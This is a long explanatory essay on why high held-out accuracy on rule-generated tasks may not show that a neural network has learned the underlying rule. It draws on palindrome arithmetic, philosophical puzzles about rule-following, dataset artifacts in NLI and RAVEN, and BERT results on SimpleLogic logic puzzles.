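# Why accuracy on held-out examples may not show that a neural network has learned the rule behind a task

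## What a held-out test on a rule-generated task measures

A held-out test is the usual way to measure how well a machine-learning system has learned a task. Researchers set aside some of their examples, train the system on the rest, and count how many of the set-aside examples it answers correctly. Often an explicit rule produced the examples. For instance, a program might write out strings of letters and label each one by whether it reads the same in both directions, or a grammar might generate sentences together with their meanings. Rules leave statistical patterns in the examples they generate, and a system can score well by using these patterns, perhaps as well as a system that uses the rule. A high score may therefore not show that the system has learned the rule, although researchers have often read it that way.

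A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, often more than there are training examples. It takes an input coded as numbers, passes it through a series of layers, each a fairly simple operation, and returns an output such as "yes" or "no". Training provides the network with examples and their correct labels, but not the rule. The parameters start at random values. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct labels. Gradient descent then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times.

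Researchers hold examples out because a network can fit its training data without finding any pattern in them. A thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), describes a well-known 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after giving every training picture a random label. The network still reached zero error on the training pictures, but it did no better than chance on new ones because the labels had no pattern to learn. A held-out test detects this kind of memorisation well, because memorised answers don't help with examples that never appeared in training.

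### What the score estimates

Call the source of the examples D. It is a procedure that produces some inputs often, some rarely and some never. Where the procedure applies an explicit rule or grammar, D is a rule-generated task distribution, which some authors call a structured task distribution. Write $r(x)$ for the rule's answer to an input $x$, and $f(x)$ for the network's. The accuracy of the network on D is the probability that the two agree:

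$$A_D(f) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x) = r(x)\,]$$

The share of correct answers on $n$ held-out examples, $\hat{A}$, estimates this probability. A held-out test is in-distribution, meaning its examples come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source.

The estimate is a good one. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the observed score misses the true accuracy by a margin $\epsilon$ or more:

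$$\Pr\left(|\hat{A} - A_D(f)| \ge \epsilon\right) \le 2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable risk $\delta$ and solving for the margin gives $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, a step set out in *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021). With 10,000 test examples and a risk of 5%, the margin is about 1.36 percentage points. With 95% confidence, a network that scores 97% on such a test has a true accuracy between about 95.6% and 98.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

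This guarantee requires only that the test examples are independent draws from D and that researchers fixed the network before anyone looked at the test. It holds for any network size, rule difficulty or training method. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, researchers lose the guarantee when they see one model's test score, use it to design another model, and run the same test again. On a rule-generated task, they can avoid this problem by generating a fresh test set. The argument against reading accuracy as proof of rule-learning does not depend on careless testing, because it would apply even if a researcher knew $A_D(f)$ exactly.

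The accuracy $A_D(f)$ is an average in which each input counts in proportion to how often D produces it. An input that turns up once in a million draws can change the accuracy by at most a millionth. Inputs that D never produces do not count at all, so a network could get every one of them wrong and still have perfect accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) similarly says that, to do well on a held-out test, a network needs a function that is approximately correct on the inputs that carry most of the probability. Accuracy also depends only on a network's answers, so two networks that return the same answers by different computations have the same accuracy.

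### The palindrome example

Suppose the rule is that a six-letter string of a's and b's must be a palindrome, meaning that its first letter equals its sixth, its second equals its fifth, and its third equals its fourth. Only 8 of the 64 possible strings are palindromes, because the first three letters of a palindrome determine the other three. D draws one of the 8 palindromes at random half the time and one of the 56 other strings at random the other half. If D instead drew all 64 strings equally often, a network could score 87.5% by always answering "no".

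A function that compares only the first and last letters, and answers "palindrome" when they match, gets every palindrome right. Of the 64 strings, 32 have matching outer letters, and 8 of those are palindromes, so the function wrongly accepts 24 non-palindromes. It correctly rejects the other 32 of the 56 non-palindromes. With palindromes and non-palindromes weighted equally, its accuracy is ½ + ½ × 32/56, or 78.6%. A function that compares the two outer pairs wrongly accepts only the 8 non-palindromes whose sole mismatch is in the middle pair, so its accuracy is ½ + ½ × 48/56, or 92.9%.

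These figures depend on how the non-palindromes are made. If the task's designer makes each one by changing the last letter of a palindrome, every non-palindrome has mismatched outer letters, and the outer-pair check scores 100%. No held-out test from this source, however large, could distinguish the check from the rule. If the designer changes a middle letter instead (the third or the fourth), every non-palindrome has matching outer letters, so the check accepts every string and scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

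A still cruder function ignores the order of the letters and accepts every string with an even number of a's. It scores 100% on both of the flipped sources, because the letters of a six-letter palindrome come in equal pairs, which makes the number of a's even, and flipping any single letter makes it odd. However, the function would also accept aabbbb, which is not a palindrome.

| Way of answering | Random non-palindromes | Last letter flipped | Middle letter flipped |
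|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the outer pair | 78.6% | 100% | 50% |
| Compare the two outer pairs | 92.9% | 100% | 50% |
| Accept an even number of a's | 78.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Apply the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A surface statistic is a measurable property of an example that correlates with the right answer but is not the rule. The number of a's is one, and whether the outer letters match is another. A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on surface statistics and works only while they correlate with the answer. Checking the outer pair is a shortcut because it always works when the designer flips last letters but is useless when the designer flips middle ones.

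Six-letter strings keep the arithmetic simple, but there are only 64 of them, so training would soon cover them all. A partial check also scores well on longer strings. For strings of $2k$ letters, a random non-palindrome passes a check of the $j$ outermost pairs with probability $(2^{k-j}-1)/(2^k-1)$, and the accuracy of the check is one minus half that probability. There are over a million forty-letter palindromes, so a training set of ordinary size leaves out nearly all of them. A function that compares only the five outermost pairs and ignores the thirty letters in the middle scores 98.4%, and a researcher might well attribute the remaining 1.6% to imperfect training.

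People who build tasks of this kind know about the problem. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 18 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by precise rules. One is the set of even-length palindromes made of 0s and 1s. About half of the examples for each language belong to it. Of the rest, about half are random strings, and the others are strings from the language with random edits, usually only a few. The researchers include the edited strings because for many languages a random string looks so unlike a member that "the classification problem becomes too easy". In the two languages where they checked the effect of edits, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, had more trouble rejecting strings that were fewer edits away from the language.

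The collection also includes the outer-pair check as a separate language, Even Pairs. Apart from the very shortest strings, it consists of all binary strings whose first and last symbols match. Butoi and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers averaged 99% on Even Pairs and 58% on the even-length palindromes. Most of the test strings were longer than any in training, so this was an out-of-distribution test, and it does not show whether the networks trained on the palindrome task had relied on the outer pair. The results do indicate that a transformer learns the outer-pair check far more easily than the palindrome rule, which is a good reason to distrust a source of examples on which the check could be mistaken for the rule.

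### The argument, premise by premise

The case against the inference from accuracy to rule has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Held-out accuracy measures how often the network's answers agree with the rule's on inputs from D.
2. Functions other than the rule can agree with it on all, or nearly all, inputs from D.
3. Training can settle on such a function.
4. So high held-out accuracy does not, by itself, show that the network has learned the rule.

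The claim about what accuracy measures is true by definition, and Hoeffding's bound makes the measurement dependable. Counting shows that rival functions exist, as with the palindromes, although tasks differ in how many rivals they admit and how simple those are. The argument depends mostly on the claim about training. If gradient descent always picked the rule out of all the functions that fit the data, a perfect score would be strong evidence for the rule, and the rivals would matter little in practice. Whether a learner picks the rule depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

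Geirhos and colleagues describe a small case in which training produced a network that used a rival to the intended rule. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have been enough to pass the held-out test, and the network had used position. The researchers add that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from using this shortcut. This one case is enough to support the premise that training can produce such a network. How often it does, and with which networks and rules, is an empirical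 question that is much harder to answer.

A high score also does not show which function the network is using, although it rules out many. A network with a true accuracy of 99% on the six-letter source with random non-palindromes cannot be relying on the outer pair alone, which would give it 78.6%, or on the two outer pairs alone, which would give it 92.9%. It could still be using any function that agrees with the rule on 99% of D.

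Geirhos and colleagues had already observed that in-distribution tests cannot distinguish between solutions of this sort. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) make the point explicitly for rule-generated tasks in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*. They study meta-learning, in which a learner trains on many related tasks so that it can quickly learn new ones of the same family. The held-out examples are therefore whole tasks, in their case grids of hidden coloured tiles laid out by a grammar. They argue that average performance on held-out examples often fails to distinguish a grasp of the structure from reliance on "statistical patterns that come about as a consequence of compositional rules". This applies even where inferring the rule from the score seems safest, because the designer deliberately put the rule into the data.

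The same group restated the argument in terms of abstraction in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023). An abstraction here is the general rule or structure that generated the examples and that holds beyond them. The group writes, a little more cautiously, that held-out performance "may not reliably distinguish" a system that has internalised the abstraction from one that has learned the statistics correlated with it.

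Both statements are about what a researcher can infer from a score, not about what networks can do. In the 2020 paper's experiments, the network did not pick up the rules, but Kumar and colleagues write that "our point is not that this inductive bias cannot be meta-learned", and they allow that even simple designs might acquire it from a rich enough training environment. A network with a perfect held-out score may well have learned the rule, whichever of the several senses of "learned" a researcher uses.

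## What it could mean to have learned the rule

People who say a network has learned a rule may mean at least four things. They may mean that it gives the right answer on every input, or that its answers stay right when the inputs change in ways that do not affect the rule. They may also mean that something inside the network represents the rule and determines the answer, or that the network goes through the same steps as the rule. These claims need different evidence, and one may be true of a network when others are not.

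### Four readings

Complete correctness means that $f(x) = r(x)$ for every input $x$ in a stated domain. A single wrong answer refutes it. For six-letter strings of a's and b's, a researcher can establish it by running the network on all 64. For forty-letter strings, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, the researcher needs either a mathematical proof about the network or a reason to trust a sample. The domain matters because a network that is right on every six-letter string may do badly on eight-letter ones.

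Robustness means that the answers stay right under changes that leave the rule intact. The palindrome rule still applies if c's and d's replace the a's and b's, if the strings get longer, or if the designer makes the non-palindromes differently. Steady accuracy after such a change is evidence that the network has learned the rule, especially if the change would break the likely shortcuts. A drop is evidence against it, unless the change has also made the task harder in some unrelated way.

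It can be hard to judge whether a model has learned a rule, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) show in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* with a dispute about letter-string analogies. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must say what MNO becomes. Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the models do worse, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count letter positions, so the models might have failed at counting rather than at analogy.

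A claim about an internal variable concerns a quantity the network computes on the way to its answer. In a palindrome network, this might record whether every pair compared so far has matched. To support the claim, researchers would need to show that the value tracks the rule even on strings where the rule and the shortcuts disagree, such as abaaaa, whose outer letters match although it is not a palindrome. They would also need to show that altering the value changes the answer, because the network may compute the value without using it.

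Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, require more than this. They distinguish following a rule from behaving in a way that a rule describes. Planets move as Newton's laws describe without representing those laws, whereas a motorist stops at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations. On their view, a system follows a rule only if it contains a representation of the rule and that representation affects what the system does. Hahn and Chater conclude that standard neural networks do not follow rules, because such networks never match an input against a stored representation. If that is right, no experiment is needed to settle the question for these networks, but experiments can test the weaker requirement that a variable stand for some quantity in the rule.

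On the most demanding reading, a network has learned the rule only if its procedure matches the rule's. But a rule can state a condition without specifying how to check it. One procedure for palindromes compares the three pairs of letters in turn, and another writes the string backwards and compares the two versions. Finding the second procedure in a network is evidence that it doesn't use the first, but hardly evidence that it failed to learn what a palindrome is. In the published version of *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2026), Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a model's strategy just because it differs from the human one. Their preprint gives the example of a network with a general method of addition that no person uses. They would count this network as competent at addition, which seems right.

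### Three hard cases

The readings lead to different conclusions about three cases: a table that stores the answer for all 64 six-letter strings, a calculator that can add only numbers of up to eight digits, and a person who understands addition but sometimes forgets to carry.

| System | Right on every input | Right after changes | Internal variable | Matching procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lookup table | Yes | Only within the table | No | No |
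| Eight-digit calculator | Only if the sum fits | Only if the sum fits | Yes, the carried digit | Yes, until it runs out of digits |
| Person who slips | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes, except when she slips |

The lookup table passes every test within its domain. Swapping a's for b's or making non-palindromes in a new way does not change its accuracy, because the table already has an entry for each resulting string. In their preprint, Millière and Rathkopf write that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, since it could not handle new cases. That is a good reason for addition, where there are always new cases, but it does not apply to a complete table for a finite domain. Anyone who still denies that the lookup table has learned the rule must appeal to longer strings or to how the table works.

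If the domain is all whole numbers, the calculator fails on infinitely many sums. However, an engineer could extend its range by adding digits without changing how it adds, whereas someone extending the table would have to supply every new answer. By Hahn and Chater's strict standard, the calculator does not follow a rule, because it contains no statement of one, even though addition is built into its circuits.

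### Performance and competence

The calculator and the forgetful person both seem to have an ability that their answers do not fully reflect. In linguistics, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. A test score is a performance, and the test is meant to measure competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". People also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar.

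Performance and competence can differ in either direction. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a competent student may perform badly because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely to explain away success. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that neither one success nor one failure is enough to show whether a capacity is present.

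Hidden competence could be used to excuse any failure, so the claim needs to be checked, usually by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Firestone describes how babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, which may only reflect poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, they stared for longer, apparently surprised. With a chimpanzee named Nim, removing the obstacle did not reveal hidden competence. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught Nim sign language, but he never acquired its grammar.

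Hu and Frank ran a similar check on language models, as Millière and Rathkopf report. They tested grammar both by asking a model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and by checking which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models often did better when probabilities were compared, which suggests that some failures came from having to answer a question about grammar.

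*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a related worry that researchers may unfairly expect near-perfect scores from a network while forgiving the same errors in people. Lampinen found that in one comparison of people and models, only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the models were given a few examples in the prompt, they matched or beat the people.

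The same check prevents a misuse of the distinction. If a network compares only the outer letters, the simpler account is that it learned to check the outer pair. The claim that it learned the palindrome rule but has trouble attending to the middle would be plausible if some aid, such as presenting the letters in pairs, led it to use the middle letters.

### Why finitely many answers fit many rules

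Any finite set of answers fits more than one rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for emeralds not examined before that time, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

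The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule it out, because a speaker whose basic words were "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen", would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman argued that people prefer "green" because it has a long record of use in past predictions, which he called entrenchment.

Saul Kripke gave an arithmetical version in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses it. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit both addition and "quaddition" (or "quus"), which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about this person makes it true that she meant addition all along.

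One answer is that she was disposed to say 125, even if nobody had asked. This has two well-known problems, which correspond to the calculator and the person who slips. Some numbers are too long for any human brain to handle, so her dispositions fit both addition and a function that differs from it only on those numbers. She might also be disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, her dispositions fit addition without carrying, and on this account she is applying that function perfectly.

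A researcher can run a network on 68 + 57 and see its answer, but an answer of 28 will not settle whether the network is adding badly or computing a different function correctly. Quaddition is also less far-fetched for networks than for people, because a network trained only on numbers below 57 could easily add correctly in that range and go wrong outside it.

David Lewis replied to Kripke that addition is a more natural function than quaddition, whose definition needs an extra "or". But training may not tend to produce what seems natural to a person, so a researcher cannot assume that the network has learned the rule that is simplest on paper. Every test rules out some rival functions and assumes that others are not worth considering, so its result is only as reliable as that assumption.

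### Rules or similarity to stored examples

Psychologists have long worried that a person who seems to apply a rule may instead be comparing each new item with remembered examples. Hahn and Chater ask whether any experiment can distinguish the two.

Suppose a creature counts as a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. One system could apply this as a rule. Another could compare each creature with a typical builder that has all three features and accept those that are similar enough. A simple neural network could also give the same answers, so we could not tell from the answers alone which system produced them.

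Hahn and Chater nevertheless think that applying a rule is really different from judging similarity. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" picks out a few properties, ignores the rest, and requires an exact match. A judgement of similarity compares a new animal with a remembered one described in equal detail, and the match can be partial. The two processes may therefore differ in how easily a system learns or changes them, and in how noise affects them, even when they give the same answers.

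The experiments they review tend to rule out one account, similarity or rules, without establishing the other. In one kind of study, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape. If they press for longer than ever when shown a shape larger than any before, they cannot be copying the response to the nearest remembered example. That is strong evidence against the similarity account, but a network with one input and one output could do the same without containing a rule. In another kind of study, people memorise letter strings that follow a hidden grammar and then judge strings written in different letters. They do slightly better than chance, which could be because they know the grammar or because they are drawing analogies with whole strings they remember.

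Hahn and Chater conclude that no single test decides between rules and similarity in general, although several kinds of evidence together may be persuasive. Testing one fully specified model against another is easier. Hahn and Chater also suspect that people use both rules and similarity, much as a court applies statutes and precedents to the same case.

High accuracy on held-out examples is weak evidence that a network has learned the rule, because those examples may closely resemble the training examples. Hahn and Chater cite a theorem about the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new item the label of the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, and if similar inputs tend to have similar labels, its error rate is at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve. That lowest rate is zero when a rule fixes every label without noise, so with enough examples the method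 could get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy by copying labels. It is poorly suited to recognising palindromes, where changing one letter can change the label, but in many other tasks similar inputs usually do have the same label.

### Identical predictions from different mechanisms

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) exactly quantifies the difference between a table and a rule for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With p = 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 = 2. There are $p^2 = 25$ pairs to add. For each pair, the system scores each of the five possible answers and converts the scores into probabilities.

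Imagine two systems that produce exactly the same probabilities for every pair. One stores a separate list of scores for each pair. The other has a single list, which gives a score for each distance between a possible answer and the right one, and reuses it for all the pairs. Lžičař counts the independent ways in which a small change to each system could alter its predictions. Adding the same amount to all five scores in a list has no effect on the probabilities, so each list allows only $p-1 = 4$ independent changes. The counts are

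$$\text{lookup table: } p^2(p-1) = 100 \qquad\qquad \text{shared rule: } p-1 = 4$$

Someone can change the lookup table's prediction for 3 + 4 without affecting the other 24 pairs, but any change to the shared list affects all 25. The difference between the two counts grows with p. When p = 11, the count is 1,210 for the lookup table and 10 for the shared list.

Researchers cannot use this count to find out what a trained network has learned. Lžičař trained small networks on every pair for p = 5, 7 and 11, with no held-out examples, and all reached 100% accuracy. For p = 5, an ordinary network allowed 100 independent changes, but only 4 when Lžičař counted just the changes that treat all pairs alike. A network designed to share one list also allowed 4.

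However, untrained networks with random parameters gave the same counts for p = 5 and p = 7, the two sizes for which Lžičař ran this control. The counts therefore reflect the network's design and the kinds of change considered, not anything the network learned in training. They specify precisely how two hypotheses about a mechanism differ, but they do not show which one is true.

A second experiment did distinguish between hypotheses, but the mechanism was known in advance because Lžičař used software that converts a written program into a transformer. The program detected an "a" followed immediately by a "b". Lžičař disabled a pair of internal features and tested which candidate pair best predicted the effect on the output. At the intermediate steps, the true pair predicted it almost perfectly, while every wrong pair of named features had a relative error of at least 0.67. At the final output,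 500 randomly chosen pairs did as well as the true one. Interventions can distinguish mechanisms that give the same answers, but only at the right place and with a specific hypothesis to test.

### Whether anything is missing if every answer is right

A behaviourist might reply that none of this matters. In its strongest form, the objection covers every answer a system would give to any input in any circumstances, not just the answers it has given. If all of those are right, it is hard to say what the system lacks, and nobody using it would ever notice a fault. People also credit one another with knowing how to add without examining anyone's brain, and it may seem unfair to ask more of a machine.

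This is a reasonable view of what "learned the rule" should mean, at least for someone who only wants correct answers. Even on this view, a held-out score is not enough to show that a network has learned the rule, because a held-out test never covers all the answers. A test of 10,000 forty-letter strings covers about one in 110 million of all possible strings. A behaviourist needs some reason to think that the network's untested answers resemble the tested ones, and one of the best places to look is how the network arrives at its answers. For instance, a network that compares all twenty pairs of letters will be right on strings that nobody has tested.

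The objection is stronger against someone who still insists on a particular mechanism after a proof that every answer is right. But the mechanism affects what happens if someone later retrains or damages the system, as the table and the shared list show. The behaviourist can count these effects as more behaviour, and then the disagreement is mostly about words.

### Learning a rule as a matter of degree

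A network may have learned only part of the rule, or may use it only some of the time. Millière and Rathkopf mention networks trained on modular addition in which a general method coexisted for a while with memorised answers that interfered with it. It would be odd to give a yes-or-no answer to whether such a network had learned the rule.

If a network shares one list of scores almost perfectly but treats each pair slightly differently, the number of independent changes can misleadingly jump to the figure for a lookup table. Lžičař therefore also measures how strongly each change affects the predictions. In one nearly shared network with p = 7, where an exact rule would allow six changes, the sixth strongest had a value of 0.15 and the seventh only 0.000014. Six changes accounted for nearly all of the effect on the predictions, so the network was very close to having a shared rule.

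Saying that a network has learned a rule to some degree requires a measure of that degree, and accuracy can be a poor one. A function that checks only five of the twenty pairs in a forty-letter string makes a quarter of the comparisons that the palindrome rule requires, yet it scores 98.4% when the non-palindromes are random.

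## How rule-generated examples give away their answers

An example can give away its answer because of how the test was built or because of the rule itself. Test designers may introduce a giveaway by accident, for instance by making all the wrong options in the same way, and they can usually fix it by building the test differently. A giveaway that follows from the rule will appear in almost any collection of examples unless someone works to keep it out. The palindrome task has both kinds. Its designer always made non-palindromes by flipping the last letter, so their outer letters never match. Every palindrome also has an even number of a's, which follows from the rule.

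### Leaks built into a benchmark

RAVEN is a set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on an intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Rules determine how the shapes, sizes and colours change along each row, and the solver picks the missing picture from eight options. The program that generated the puzzles made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer.

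Suppose the right answer is a large grey triangle. The wrong options might include a small grey triangle, a large black triangle and a large grey square. If the program changes the size in three of the seven wrong options, the colour in two and the shape in two, then five of the eight options are large, six are grey and six are triangles. Only the right answer has the most common value of every attribute, so a solver can find it by majority vote without looking at the grid.

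Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks could learn to do this. Networks trained on the options alone did far better than the one in eight expected from guessing. They then built a repaired version, I-RAVEN, in which the program picks an attribute and gives half the options the right value and half a wrong one. It then splits each group in the same way using a second attribute, and again using a third. This produces all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so each value appears four times and no option stands out. Networks given only these options did about as well as guessing.

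People who write examples by following instructions can leave similar clues to the answers. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise, might be true, or must be false. For a large dataset called SNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypothesis. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, its accuracy was 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

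The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a premise, they often added a word such as "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write something that might or might not be true, they added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were of this type. To write something that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped a number. Gururangan and colleagues suspect the instructions encouraged some of this, because the sample answers for a premise about two dogs in a field included "There are animals outdoors".

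To find out whether full systems used these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard). The best of three systems that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap supports their conclusion that such systems rely heavily on the clues, although the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. But these systems were probably using the premise as well, because a system that ignored it would be unlikely to get 72.7% on examples chosen because a classifier without the premise had failed on them.

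Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar check on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only network beat the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset whose sentence pairs came from templates, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for systems that read both sentences (80.6%). It did not beat the most common label on the other four. One of those four datasets pairs a premise such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient" with a hypothesis that replaces "they" with either "dogs" or "people". Poliak and colleagues had thought this design would especially help a hypothesis-only network, but the network did no better than chance. So rule-generated datasets do not always give away their answers, at least not in a way that this network could detect.

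Removing one clue can create another. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two types of hypothesis and become a clue to those instead. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across the labels rather than deleting examples. A fix can also seem to work because the check was too weak. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and GoldenSwag is a filtered version of it. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models prompted with only the choices do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, which suggests the filtering worked. But when the researchers trained a model on the choices alone, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

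Built-in leaks are still common. In the same study, a model scored 51% on MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, without being given the question or its image. Using language models to write the examples does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models give away their labels much as human-written ones do.

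These scores measure how much a model could gain from a leak, but a model that can see the question may not use the leak. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that training a model to reason before answering improved its accuracy more on full questions than on the choices alone, so most of that improvement probably came from reading the question. A high score can also look like the result of a leak when it has another cause. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of twelve current models could reconstruct about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four answer choices. Models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. However, the gap grew from 7.4 to 14.5 points when the researchers withheld the choices, so the models cannot simply have inferred the answers from the choices. They may have seen those questions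 in training, or the questions may have been easier.

### SimpleLogic, a task with nothing but the rule

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that careful design is not enough to make held-out tests of logical reasoning trustworthy. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the random-label experiment.) They used SimpleLogic, a family of puzzles in which a program writes every puzzle in a fixed format and computes the answer, so human habits cannot affect the examples.

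Each puzzle has some facts, such as "Alice is shiny", and some if-then statements, such as "If shiny, then tame". Logicians call the if-then statements clauses, and each one has up to three conditions. The puzzle asks whether one further statement, the query, is provable. A statement is provable if it is one of the facts, or if it is the conclusion of a clause whose conditions are all provable. This definition is the rule the network is supposed to learn. Each puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and has up to four times as many clauses as adjectives. The meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answer.

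One way to apply the rule is forward chaining. The solver starts with a list of the facts, adds the conclusion of every clause whose conditions are all on the list, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In one of the published puzzles, which has more than sixty clauses, the facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. The first round adds "tame", among other conclusions. The second adds "friendly" from the clause "If tame, then friendly", and the third adds "dull" from "If friendly, then dull". Because the proof takes three rounds, the query has depth 3. The puzzles go up to depth 6.

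Zhang and colleagues first proved that the network they planned to train was capable of solving the puzzles. This was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They set its parameters by hand so that the first layer reads the puzzle and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. For every condition in every clause, the layer looks for the same adjective among the facts and conclusions and copies its truth value, which comes out between 0.8 and 1 if the adjective has been proved and between 0 and 0.2 if not. Clauses with fewer than three conditions get extra ones that are always true. The layer then adds up the three values to get $s$ and computes

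$$10\,[\max(0,\, s-2.3) - \max(0,\, s-2.4)]$$

If all three conditions hold, $s$ is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion becomes true. If any condition fails, $s$ is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. A BERT with $n$ layers can solve every puzzle up to depth $n-2$ in this way, and the standard twelve-layer version that Zhang and colleagues built solved all those up to depth 10. The network is therefore large enough to hold the rule, so if a trained BERT fails on these puzzles, its size is not the cause.

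### Two sources of the same puzzles

The researchers used two methods to draw puzzles, rather than drawing all possible puzzles equally often, because over 99.99% of possible puzzles have 30 adjectives and 120 clauses. Rule-Priority (RP) chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and clauses, fills in the facts and clauses at random, and then works out the answer. Label-Priority (LP) first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice and then writes facts and clauses that agree with those choices. Both methods can produce every SimpleLogic puzzle, and the rule is the same for both. Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 puzzles of each depth with each method and trained BERT on most of them.

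They also trained BERT on a mixture of RP and LP puzzles and tested it on LP\*, a slight variation on LP whose puzzles tend to have more alternative proofs. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Depth | Train RP, test RP | Train RP, test LP | Train LP, test LP | Train LP, test RP | Train both, test both | Train both, test LP\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
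| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

Each network scored at least 95% at every depth on held-out puzzles from its own source. But at depth 6, the network trained on RP scored 95.5% on RP puzzles and 57.3% on LP puzzles. Training on both sources did not prevent a similar drop on LP\*. A researcher who had only the scores on held-out puzzles from the same source would probably have concluded that BERT had learned to reason.

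### Why more clauses make a query easier to prove

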